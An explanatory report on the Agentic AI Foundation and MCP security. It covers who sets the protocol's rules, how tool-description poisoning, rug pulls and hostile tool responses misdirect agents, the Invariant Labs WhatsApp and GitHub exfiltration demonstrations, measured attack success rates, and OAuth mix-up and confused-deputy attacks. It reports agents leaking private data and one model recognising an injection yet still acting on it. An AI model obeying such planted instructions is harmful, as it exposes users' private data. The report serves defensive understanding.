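# The Agentic AI Foundation and the security of agent protocols

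## The foundation, the Model Context Protocol and who sets the security rules

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) hosts open-source projects for AI agents. It is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that also hosts Linux and Kubernetes, software many companies use to run their servers. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox or running code, and carries them out over several steps with little human help. The new foundation's best-known project is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which AI applications use outside tools and data. Agents that use MCP can read private documents and act on people's accounts, so a weakness in the protocol or the software around it can lead to stolen data or unwanted actions.

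The Linux Foundation announced the AAIF on 9 December 2025 with three projects from three companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, contributed MCP, a protocol it had released in November 2024. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, contributed an agent named goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a file format for guiding coding agents. By then developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers (programs that offer tools or data to AI applications), according to the launch announcement from the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted the protocol. Use has grown a great deal since. Dwayne McDaniel, in *AGNTCon + MCPCon 2026*, an account of the foundation's October 2026 conference, relays a figure of 4.17 billion downloads since MCP first appeared. (Downloads include automated installs, so this is nowhere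 near a count of users.)

Companies join the foundation as Platinum, Gold or Silver members, and its Associate members include universities and public bodies. The launch announcement named 49 members, eight of them Platinum: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Membership grew from 146 in February 2026 to 305 on 22 October, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) listed the US National Institute of Standards and Technology among its new Associates.

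On the same day, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced four more projects, bringing the total to ten. The descriptions below are based on that announcement and the foundation's *Projects* page.

| Project | Joined | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | December 2025 | Connects AI applications to outside tools and data |
| goose | December 2025 | An agent that can write and run code, and that works with any language model |
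| AGENTS.md | December 2025 | A text format for giving coding agents guidance about a software project |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | 2026 | A protocol, created at Google, by which agents exchange information and tasks |
| agentgateway | 2026 | A gateway (a program that checks, limits and records traffic) between agents, models and tools |
| Agent Router | 2026 | A gateway, formerly Envoy AI Gateway, that connects applications to models and MCP tools |
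| Agent Skills | October 2026 | A format for packages of instructions and scripts that agents load when they need them |
| Open Responses | October 2026 | A common format for requests to language models from different providers |
| OpenEnv | October 2026 | A framework for building the simulated environments in which developers train agents |
| OpenSandbox | October 2026 | A platform for running agents and their code in isolation |

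The gateways and OpenSandbox are plainly relevant to security. AGENTS.md and Agent Skills are less obviously relevant, but both give an agent text it is supposed to follow, so anyone who can edit that text can steer the agent.

### How a request travels through MCP

Suppose a user tells an assistant to find a free hour on Thursday and email a colleague to suggest it. The application the user runs is the host, which contains or calls the language model. The task needs two servers, one for the calendar and one for email, and they may well come from different companies. Inside the host, a separate client manages the connection to each server.

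1. The host's clients ask each server which tools it offers. Each server returns the tools' names, their parameters and a description of what each tool does and when to use it, and the host places all of this in the model's input. The host has to trust each server to describe its tools honestly, because the model relies on those descriptions when it picks one. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions to the model in them.

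2. The user types the request. The user has to trust the host, which sees everything that follows and usually holds the credentials for both accounts.

3. The model responds with a short piece of structured text: the name of a calendar tool and Thursday's date. Nothing has happened yet. The host decides whether to run the call and whether to ask the user first. If it doesn't ask, the user is trusting the model's choice.

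4. The calendar client sends the call to the calendar server, normally with an access token, a credential that shows what the client may see. The client has to trust that it has reached the real calendar service. The server has to trust that the token is genuine and that the user meant this application to have it.

5. The server returns Thursday's events and the host adds them to the model's input. The server can be perfectly honest here and the events still hostile, since anyone able to send the user an invitation can write text into the calendar. Text that a model reads as data but follows as a command is a prompt injection. Trusting the calendar server therefore means trusting, to some degree, every stranger whose words it passes on.

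6. The model writes a second call, with Priya's address and a message, and the email client sends it to the email server. The email server has to trust the host. It sees a valid request with a valid token, and it has no means of telling whether the user approved the message or whether a line in a calendar invitation prompted it.

7. The email server confirms, and the model tells the user that the message has gone out. The user trusts that report, or opens the sent folder and looks.

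The calendar and email servers never exchange messages. Data passes from the calendar to the email through the model's input, inside the host, so neither server's operator can see the whole path. Careful permissions on each server therefore don't make the system safe. A model that is allowed to read the calendar and send email can mail the calendar to a stranger.

The current revision of the protocol, dated 2026-07-28, removed sessions, which had let remote servers group a series of requests. As Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains, a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as an unfinished email draft, now issues a handle instead and receives it back as an ordinary tool argument. The path above stays the same, but the server also has to check that whoever presents the handle is entitled to it.

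### What the protocol cannot enforce

MCP departs most clearly from established practice when a client first contacts a server. Much of the web uses OAuth, a family of standards that lets users give an application access to a service without giving it their password. Ordinarily the application's developer registers it with the service in advance, so when a scheduling app asks for someone's calendar, the calendar company already has a record of the app and its developer. An MCP client may instead contact a server for the first time, without prior registration, while the user is waiting for an answer.

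David Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, put connections between unknown clients and servers at the center of MCP's security problem. Nalley is a director at AWS and had just become chair of the foundation's Governing Board. He wrote that these connections remove the high-trust relationship that registration creates, and that malicious actors can trick users into granting access they should not. He credited the second point to a talk by Paul Carleton, an MCP maintainer at Anthropic. He listed three remedies: documents that clients use to identify themselves, trust based on registries, and tests of whether software follows the specification. Aaron Parecki, who directs identity standards at the login company Okta, also discussed MCP's security at the October conference. According to McDaniel's summary of his talk, most of OAuth works well for MCP, and client identification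 is the part that needed attention. The two accounts are compatible, though Parecki's makes the problem look much easier to solve.

Even a complete fix for client identification would cover only the fourth step of the calendar example. The wider problem is that MCP cannot enforce its principles on consent and data sharing at the protocol level, as its maintainers acknowledge in the specification overview for the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025). They require that users explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations, and that users keep control over what data they share, but they leave it to implementors to build the consent screens and access controls.

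They could hardly do otherwise, because a protocol fixes the form of the messages between client and server, while the user gives consent through the host's interface. The email server receives the same message whether the user read the approval prompt, clicked through it without reading, or never saw one. Conformance tests can check the messages but not whether anybody understood what they were approving, so a buyer can infer very little from a product's MCP support about whether it requests approval before acting.

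### Who decides what

The foundation decides which projects to host. MCP's own maintainers decide what the protocol requires, including its security rules.

The foundation's Governing Board sets its overall direction. It began with representatives of the eight Platinum companies, and Zhong Wu of Shopify joined in January 2026 to represent Gold members. The board appointed a Technical Committee with one seat for each Platinum member. The committee defines the requirements for new projects and reviews applications in meetings that anyone can watch. According to the foundation's instructions for applicants, a project needs votes from more than half of the whole committee, or at least five of the eight, and then the board's approval. A project's backers don't have to be members of the foundation, and having a project accepted doesn't give them a board seat.

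MCP's rules are older than the foundation. In July 2025 the maintainers used the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog to introduce a formal governance model and Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), the main way for anyone to propose a change. An author writes a proposal and finds a group within the project to sponsor it. After public discussion, the sponsor submits the proposal for review, and the Core Maintainers accept or reject it. Under the Model Context Protocol's guidelines for proposals, the author of an accepted proposal then adds the new specification text and the matching changes to the protocol's machine-readable schema. The removal of sessions went through this process as SEP-2567. The process does not include a vote by the foundation's board or its Technical Committee.

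The Lead Maintainers appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. According to the Model Context Protocol's governance page, only Lead Maintainers can propose amendments to the governance rules, and an amendment needs approval from two-thirds of the Core Maintainers. Two known Lead Maintainers are David Soria Parra, who co-created MCP, and Den Delimarsky, whose promotion the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog announced in April 2026. Both work at Anthropic.

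So the move to a neutral foundation did not end Anthropic's influence over the protocol, and it probably wasn't meant to. At the October conference, Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, made a narrower case for neutrality. He said an open-source license had made the code of MCP and goose available to everyone, but the founding companies still controlled the trademarks and roadmaps, and other firms needed assurance that a competitor could not redirect a technology they depended on. There are also checks on the Lead Maintainers. They have to explain their reasoning in public, and the Core Maintainers who vote on proposals include people from other companies, such as Clare Liguori of AWS, who joined in April 2026.

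Day-to-day security work follows the same division. MCP's maintainers handle reports of flaws, and Delimarsky said they aim to assess a report of a critical flaw in two days and fix the problem in seven. The foundation runs conferences, certifies people's knowledge of MCP and publishes practitioners' guides to securing MCP servers. It also gives rival companies a place to cooperate. Nalley said its neutral governance made it possible for OpenAI and Anthropic to work together on MCP Apps, a January 2026 extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation.

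### The working groups on security and identity

The foundation does its own security work through working groups. The board set up seven in early 2026, all open to members at every level, and two of them deal directly with the trust problems in the calendar example.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* page, the Security and Privacy group is responsible for "establishing the industry benchmark for secure agentic operations". Its work covers security by design, standard best practices and methods of adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Alexander Frazer of Runlayer, a company that works on securing agents and MCP, chairs the group, and Junjie Bu of Google is co-chair. Frazer's speaker biography for AGNTCon + MCPCon Japan describes the group's aim more modestly, as building community consensus on standards and best practices.

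Grant Miller of IBM chairs the Identity and Trust group, and Alper Dedeoğlu of SAP is co-chair. The group covers how an agent proves who it is and on whose behalf it acts, especially when it works across several organizations or hands part of a task to another agent. If the calendar assistant passed the email to a second agent from another company, for example, the email server would need to check whether the user's permission covered that agent too. Nalley added that the group would look for ways to give agents autonomy while keeping a human in the loop.

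Both groups make proposals to the Governing Board and the Technical Committee, neither of which votes on MCP's specification. A recommendation on approval prompts, for example, would therefore become part of the protocol only if someone also took it through the SEP process. Product makers could adopt it without waiting for that. Searches found no published documents from either group.

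## How hostile text in tools and their outputs misdirects an agent

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text. The host can label the parts, but nothing ensures that the model will treat them differently. According to a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), models can't reliably tell the user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in the content they read.

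An injected instruction does little harm unless the agent can act on it. The developer Simon Willison calls the three capabilities that together make data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The calendar assistant has all three, as do many other agents that combine harmless-looking tools from several servers. The maintainers therefore treat risk as a property of the session rather than of any single server.

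### Where the text comes in

A server's developer writes its tool descriptions, and the model reads all of them before any tool runs, including those of tools it never calls. A poisoned description can therefore include instructions for using a different company's tool, such as adding a recipient to every email. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommend at most 128 characters for a tool's name but set no limit on the length of its description, so attackers can write long instructions there.

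Whoever writes a tool's description also writes its parameter descriptions, which explain what to put in each field of a call. The model receives both together, but the parameter descriptions matter most when it fills in the fields. Suppose an attacker gives a calculator tool an extra field for notes and writes in the field's description that it should contain the contents of a password file. If the model complies, the call sends the passwords to the attacker's server, so the attacker needs no separate way to get them out.

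Far more people can write into a tool's response, as the hostile calendar invitation showed. The model reads the response in the middle of a task, and hostile text in it can change which calls the model makes next.

### Two demonstrations from 2025

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how a malicious server can misuse a trusted one. The company, which sells security software for agents, connected an agent to a legitimate WhatsApp server and to a malicious server of its own. The malicious server offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. The user saw a harmless description and approved the tool. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description, which told the model to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach the user's chat history. Security researchers call such a change after approval a rug pull.

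The agent did not need to call the fact-of-the-day tool. It read the tool's new description and then misused the WhatsApp server, so isolating the malicious server's code would not have stopped the attack. The user had to approve the outgoing message, but the approval dialog in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, showed only a short greeting. The chat history was far off to the right, with no visible scrollbar. The altered recipient was just a phone number, which few people would check.

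Two days later Invariant Labs added an experiment with no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, and when the agent listed recent chats, it read the message and leaked the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder because the researchers had to disguise their text as part of the server's data format. They suspected that training had taught models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions.

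Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) describes an attack that used the same weakness against GitHub, the site where many developers keep their code. Anyone can file an issue, usually a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers planted instructions in an issue and asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the owner's private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one. The published material included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks users to approve each tool call by default, but the researchers noted that many users choose to always allow these calls.

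Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't solve this by patching its server, because the server had done nothing wrong. It recommended that the host limit an agent to one repository per session. (It also recommended its own products.)

GitHub has since made such attacks harder. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced checks for exposed credentials in tool calls involving public repositories, but these would not have stopped the demonstration, because a salary is not a credential. In December, GitHub (2025) announced that its server now removes invisible characters and hidden markup by default. This would not have helped either, because the planted issue, reproduced in Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, used ordinary visible sentences. The December release also added a lockdown mode, which withholds text written in public repositories by people who lack permission to change the code. That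 would have blocked the planted issue, but users have to switch it on. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, a flaw in lockdown mode meant that a server shared by several people could apply one user's access rights to another and so let outsiders' text through.

### How often the attacks succeed

The demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how often they do. Shaikh and Montaruli measured their success rate in July 2026 in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They tested 11 frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. Combining these 12 setups with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios gave 9,720 trials. In each trial, the agent had access to a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. The researchers gave the agent an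 ordinary request and logged any traffic to the attacker's address.

The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 trials that produced a result (22.9%), where success meant that the agent made a call the attacker wanted. The attacker's address received traffic in 742 trials, and that traffic included the secret in 255 of them, or 2.8% of all results. The 2.8% probably understates the danger, because in 1,067 of the successful trials the agent put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which only recorded the call. A real attacker could have written a tool that did more.

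Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of trials with Claude Fable 5, 12.4% with GPT-5.5 and 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro. Newer models weren't always safer. The rate for Mistral Large 3 was 43.7%, twice that of Mistral Large 2. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those cases it identified the prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

Nine of the 12 setups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The others differed for reasons unrelated to any intended defense. Pydantic AI, for example, refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 scenarios. Shaikh and Montaruli also inspected the code and found that none of the frameworks checks tool descriptions for hostile content. They concluded that all the resistance they observed came from the models, which is a little too strong because the averages hide differences within individual models. For Llama 4 Maverick,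 the success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across those nine setups, so a developer using it has good reason to care about the framework.

Hostile instructions in tool descriptions succeeded 27.2% of the time. An attack on the values in a tool call succeeded 51.9% of the time, but that figure appears to come from a single scenario, judging by the number of trials. Attacks that hid text in invisible characters never succeeded.

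The study has limits that matter when comparing models. All the scenarios used or extended published techniques, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training. Each trial involved one request, not a long conversation. The researchers also didn't measure how well the agents completed the same tasks without an attack. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 27B succeeded about 4% of the time, much less often than attacks on GPT-5.5, so it isn't clear whether those two models resisted the attacks or were just bad at using the tools.

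In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) place more emphasis on the application around the model. In November 2025 they tested four tool-poisoning attacks on seven finished products: reading sensitive files, logging the user's activity, creating phishing links and running a remote script. All four succeeded in Cursor. Claude Desktop blocked three and partly blocked the logging attack. Cline, a coding agent, blocked three but ran the script when explicitly instructed to.

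The test can't show that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, as the researchers argued, because the products didn't all use the same model. Cursor ran on its default mix of models and Gemini CLI on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also credit several of the blocked attacks to refusals by the model. There is still some evidence that the client matters, since Claude Desktop and Claude Code both used Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only Claude Desktop fully blocked the file-reading attack. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a finished product can add warnings and approval dialogs that a bare framework lacks.

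### Whether MCP itself makes injection worse

Prompt injection is older than MCP, so it is worth asking whether the protocol adds to the problem. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, argued that it does. They examined the specification as it stood in late 2024 and identified three weaknesses:

- Servers declare their own capabilities, and the client has no way to verify them.
- A server can use sampling, a feature for requesting text from the host's model, to submit a prompt that looks as if the user wrote it.
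- The protocol sets no boundaries between servers, so output from one can influence calls to another.

They then ran 847 attack scenarios on three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, they connected equivalent tools to the models without MCP. They also tested their proposed fix, an extension called AttestMCP. It adds signed certificates for a server's capabilities, authenticates messages, labels sampling requests with their origin and asks the user before data passes between servers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in each setup.

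| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved files or records | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attacks spreading between servers | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Prompts sent through sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the increase from MCP as 23–41%. These are percentage points, and the range leaves out the smaller rise of 16.6 points for retrieved files and records. More servers also meant more risk. With one server under the attacker's control, the success rate rose from 47.8% when it was the only server to 78.3% when there were five. (Press reports have credited the 78.3% to Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, but it appears in Maloyan and Namiot's own results.)

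The doubling of the overall rate is a bit hard to explain. Both setups used the same hostile text and equivalent tools, so the difference presumably came from how the MCP version presented that text to the model. The paper doesn't separate the effects of the protocol from those of the researchers' test design, so other MCP hosts might show a smaller effect, or none.

AttestMCP's certificates and message authentication show who sent a message, but a properly certified server can still pass on a hostile email. Much of the protection between servers must therefore come from restricting the flow of data. In a separate test, Maloyan and Namiot found that blocking all flows between servers cut attack success to 8.7% but reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. Asking the user before allowing a flow kept task completion at 87.4%, but 31.7% of attacks succeeded. AttestMCP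 asks the user by default, yet the paper reports its attack success rate as 8.7%, the figure for blocking all flows. The measurements also assume that users review every prompt carefully. AttestMCP adds only a small delay, a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message before caching.

#### The deprecation of sampling

The July 2026 revision deprecated sampling, the feature with the highest attack success rate in the table, but not mainly for security reasons. In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, the proposal that the maintainers adopted, Van Gent (2026) argued that sampling was complicated to implement, that few clients supported it, and that servers could call a model provider directly. The proposal mentions a reduced risk of prompt injection and data theft as a benefit, but does not cite Maloyan and Namiot.

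The paper reported that Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue gave users no sign that a prompt had come from a server. Because so few clients support sampling, some of these products may have had nothing to display. The paper also describes sampling as a capability that servers declare, but in the protocol, clients declare it.

Servers can still use sampling to send hostile prompts, although the feature is deprecated. Under the Model Context Protocol schedule, it can be removed no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. In the current revision, a server can no longer send a separate sampling request, but it can include one in its response to another request. According to the protocol's documentation for Python developers, the client code that handled separate sampling requests also handles these. A host that still supports sampling therefore has to treat the prompts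 in them as untrusted.

### The protocol's defenses and where they fail

MCP's strictest rule on distrust requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are short labels, such as one marking a tool as read-only, and a malicious developer can put that label on a tool that deletes files. The rule doesn't cover tool descriptions, which are more useful to an attacker. Extending it to them would give only limited protection, because the host must still show the model a tool's description for the model to use the tool.

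The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call and that clients show the inputs before sending them. The WhatsApp demonstration got past this check with a message too wide for the approval dialog to show in full, and the GitHub demonstration worked if the user had chosen to always allow calls. Better dialogs would stop the first trick. But even a clear dialog shows only what the agent is about to do, not whose instruction led to it, and people who see dozens of prompts a day tend to stop reading them.

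The current rules on tools do not require signed definitions or renewed approval when a description changes. Under these rules, a server should notify clients when its tools change, but this does not help when the server is the attacker. A client could protect itself by pinning, which means storing a fingerprint of the description the user approved and refusing to use the tool if the text later changes. SEP-1766, a proposal to add fingerprints to MCP, was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *Preemptive Implementation of SEP-1766 (Digest Pinning) and SEP-1763 (Interceptor Framework)* (2026). An individual draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, covers both signing and pinning, but it is not a standard.

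Pinning would have caught the changed description in the WhatsApp case, but not a description that was hostile from the start or the hostile message in the follow-up experiment. Signing has a similar gap, because an attacker can sign a poisoned description.

Software can also scan descriptions for suspicious wording. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner rejected only 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they mentioned another tool by name. It missed attacks written in other languages and attacks in tool responses. Scanning is still worth doing because it takes few resources.

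Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of the problem to four organizations, all of which rejected them. The team behind MCP's development kit replied that the host's review of tool calls is the protection against rug pulls, but that safeguard failed in the WhatsApp demonstration. The maintainers of LangChain, the most downloaded framework in the study, said their library was not the place for validation. Microsoft said the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. Each position is defensible on its own, but none of them protects a user who installs a malicious server.

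A more promising defense would track the whole session, so that after an agent reads untrusted text, the host could block any action that might send private data out, or require approval for it. MCP's maintainers have discussed this approach, and in March 2026 they had five open proposals for annotations or related features, some of which would help a host recognize dangerous combinations of tools. They caution that annotations guarantee nothing, and that firm limits have to come from controls such as sandboxes and network restrictions.

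These rules do not cover AGENTS.md or Agent Skills, whose text an agent is supposed to follow. Training a model to be suspicious of instructions in tool results may therefore do little when a developer downloads a project with a stranger's AGENTS.md file or installs a stranger's skill. A well-meant skill can also expose an agent to text from outsiders. Snyk's *whatsapp-mcp* (2026), an April security audit of a skill for using WhatsApp through MCP, rated the skill a medium risk because it has the agent read chat histories and group messages, which could contain hostile instructions. The audit identified a possible route for an attack, not an actual attack, but Invariant Labs had used the same route a year earlier.

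## How a client gets permission to use a server

A server can require an access token before it runs any tool, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the current specification that covers tokens, makes this optional. Developers who add authorization to a server that clients reach over HTTP, the web's standard way of carrying requests, should follow the OAuth procedure below unless they have a good reason not to. A server that runs as a program on the user's own computer should normally skip the procedure and take its credentials from its environment, usually settings supplied when the program starts.

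The June 2025 revision of the protocol also labels authorization optional (Model Context Protocol, 2025), so *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) is wrong to say that this revision made OAuth compulsory for hosted servers.

### From refusal to token

When the calendar assistant first connects to the calendar server, it sends a request without a token. The server refuses, and the client obtains a short file in which the server lists one or more authorization servers, the services that check the user's consent and issue tokens. An authorization server may belong to the calendar company or to someone else, such as the login provider the user's employer has chosen. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) explains that the client therefore doesn't have to guess where to go, and an attacker can't redirect it elsewhere.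 This protection fails if the calendar server itself is malicious, because it can list an authorization server that the attacker runs.

The client then downloads the authorization server's description, which includes its issuer identifier, a web address that serves as the server's name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to discard the description if this identifier differs from the one the client looked up. This prevents an attacker's authorization server from impersonating the calendar company's.

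Next, the client identifies itself, preferably by giving the address of a file that describes it. The file lists the addresses where the client accepts replies, and the authorization server must not send a reply anywhere else. This stops an attacker from making a request in the client's name and collecting the reply at another website.

The client opens the authorization server's sign-in page in the user's browser. The user signs in there, so the client never sees the password. The user then decides whether to grant the permissions the client requests, which OAuth calls scopes. A client with permission only to read a calendar can't delete anything from it, even if hostile text misdirects the agent.

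If the user approves, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived authorization code, which the client exchanges for a token. Two additions protect this exchange:

- Before opening the browser, the client generates a random secret and sends a fingerprint of it. It reveals the secret only when it redeems the code, so a thief who intercepts the code alone can't use it. This method is known as PKCE, and a client must give up if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for it.
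- The client names the MCP server it wants to use, and an authorization server that supports this feature issues a token for that server only.

The client attaches the token to every later request. The calendar server must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this server. Without the second check, a malicious recipe server could take a token it had received from the user's client and send it to the calendar server. The calendar server might accept it if both servers relied on the same authorization server. Some authorization servers ignore the client's request to limit a token to one server, which makes the second check harder, but the calendar server must still do it.

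### Five revisions in under two years

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced the first four revisions. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the fifth.

| Revision | Authorization |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No framework |
| 2025-03-26 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE for servers reached over HTTP; clients can register automatically |
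| 2025-06-18 | Separate authorization servers; tokens bound to one MCP server |
| 2025-11-25 | Clients preferably identify themselves with Client ID Metadata Documents |
| 2026-07-28 | Six changes to make authorization safer and more consistent; automatic registration deprecated |

MCP began mainly as a way to connect an application to programs on the same computer, which helps explain the blank first row. The early sample servers set a poor example. *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a study by Astrix Security, reports that nearly all of them relied on broad credentials that never expired (Skverer, 2025).

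The March 2025 revision added OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that combines OAuth 2.0 and later security advice in one document. In June, as Parecki (2025) announced, the job of signing users in and issuing tokens moved from MCP servers to separate authorization servers, so a company could use the login system it already had.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, a September article for the foundation, went through the six changes in the latest revision:

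- Clients must check which authorization server sent a reply if the reply names its issuer.
- Clients must not reuse credentials from one authorization server at another.
- Clients that register automatically must state whether they are web or native applications.
- The rules explain more clearly how a client finds a server's metadata and authorization server.
- A client asking for further permissions should also request those it asked for earlier, so that it doesn't lose them.
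- The rules now explain how to request refresh tokens, with which a client can obtain new access tokens during a long task.

None of these ideas is new to OAuth, as Tabata pointed out. The first two prevent specific attacks or leaks of credentials, while the others mostly help different companies' software work together.

### Why a web address replaced registration

Under Dynamic Client Registration, the automatic method from March 2025, a client sends its name and reply addresses to the authorization server and gets back an identifier. This requires no prior arrangement between the two, which suits MCP. But the authorization server has to keep a record of every client that registers, and it often has no good way to check the information the client sent. Zhou and colleagues found authorization servers that let anyone register any reply address anonymously. An attacker could register an address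 they controlled, trick a user into approving access and receive the authorization code.

With a Client ID Metadata Document, the client's identifier is the web address of a file on its developer's site. The authorization server reads this file when needed, so the client doesn't have to register first. Parecki (2025) summarized the trust model as "If you trust example.com, you trust the client." An authorization server can accept clients from any domain or only from domains it trusts, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the method. The same identifier works at every authorization server that supports these documents.

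A developer who controls a domain can still be dishonest and put a misleading name in the file. Desktop applications are also vulnerable because they usually receive the code at "localhost", the address of the user's own computer. A malicious program on that computer can use a genuine application's identifier and wait for the code at the same address. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the authorization server to show the user where the reply will go, and recommends a warning if it can only go to localhost. Few users will understand that warning. The method also creates a new risk for authorization servers, because a stranger can supply an address inside the company's private network and make the server request it.

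Dynamic Client Registration is deprecated but still works. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) lists it as the fallback when a client has no existing registration and the authorization server doesn't support metadata documents. The protocol's deprecation policy gives developers at least twelve months before the maintainers can remove a feature.

### A mix-up attack, step by step

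A client that uses several authorization servers can lose track of which one sent it a code. Emily Lauber of Microsoft led the MCP group that worked on this problem. Her *Mix Up Attacks in MCP* explains it with the example of a cat that steals from guinea pigs, and the same attack works on the calendar assistant.

Suppose the assistant already uses the calendar company's honest authorization server. The user adds a recipe server whose developer is an attacker and runs a malicious authorization server. The assistant receives replies from both authorization servers at the same address.

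1. The recipe server names the attacker's authorization server. The assistant records that server as the issuer it expects to hear from and opens the user's browser there.
2. The attacker's server redirects the browser to the calendar company's authorization server, with a request for calendar access in the assistant's name. It copies the assistant's PKCE fingerprint into the request.
3. The user sees the calendar company's real consent page, naming an assistant they already use, and approves.
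4. The calendar company's authorization server sends a code to the assistant. With the code comes the "iss" parameter, which identifies the calendar company's server as the issuer.
5. If the assistant ignores "iss", it assumes that the code came from the attacker's server. It sends the code there, along with its PKCE secret, and asks for a token.
6. The attacker redeems both at the calendar company's authorization server and gets a token for the user's calendar. The attacker can then give the assistant a token for the recipe server, so that the connection works and nobody notices.

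Checking "iss", as set out in the internet standard RFC 9207, stops the attack after step 4. The assistant expects a reply from the attacker's server, but "iss" names the calendar company's server, so the assistant discards the code. PKCE does not stop this attack because the assistant sends the secret to the attacker's server.

Clients could also defend themselves by using a different reply address for each authorization server. *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026), the proposal behind the new rule, rejected this because a client's metadata document is a fixed file and can't list an address for every authorization server the client might encounter.

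The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to compare any "iss" they receive with the issuer they recorded, character for character. Authorization servers should send "iss" but don't have to. If it is missing, the client must reject the reply when the authorization server has advertised that it sends one, and otherwise continues. Other sources differ on whether the check is mandatory. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the foundation from a week before the release, described it as a requirement for clients, while the title of Lauber's proposal uses only the word "Recommend". Tabata's later article correctly states that clients must validate the parameter when it is present.

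That last exception leaves a gap because, in the example, the assistant would look for the advertisement in the attacker's metadata, and the attacker would leave it out. The user is therefore safe only if the calendar company's server sends "iss". The maintainers expect to require servers to send it in a future revision.

### Servers that act for someone else

Many MCP servers are intermediaries. Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 also obtained authorization from another service, such as a notes application whose data they offered to agents. This creates two more ways for the wrong party to gain authority.

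In token passthrough, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server accepts a token that was issued for another service and forwards it there without checking it. This saves the developer work, but the other service may be unable to tell who is making the request, and someone with a stolen token can reach the data through the MCP server. MCP's *Security Best Practices* also warns that clients may get around limits on the number of requests. The specification bans token passthrough. An MCP server must accept only tokens issued for it and must get a separate token for any service it calls.

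A server can obey that ban and still become a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its own authority on the attacker's behalf. MCP's maintainers worry about this happening to a server that uses one fixed client identifier with an outside service for every assistant. Once the user has approved that identifier, the service stores a cookie in their browser so that they don't have to approve it again.

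An attacker registers a client with the MCP server, gives their own website as the reply address and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips its consent page. The MCP server receives the service's approval and sends its own authorization code to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and can use the server as if they were the user. PKCE doesn't prevent this because the attacker started the request and so knows the secret.

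To stop the attack, the MCP server must ask the user to approve each new client before contacting the outside service. Its consent page must name the client, list the permissions and show where the reply will go. Deprecating Dynamic Client Registration will make the attack less common, but some of these servers remain vulnerable, according to MCP guidance.

### How Agent2Agent handles identity

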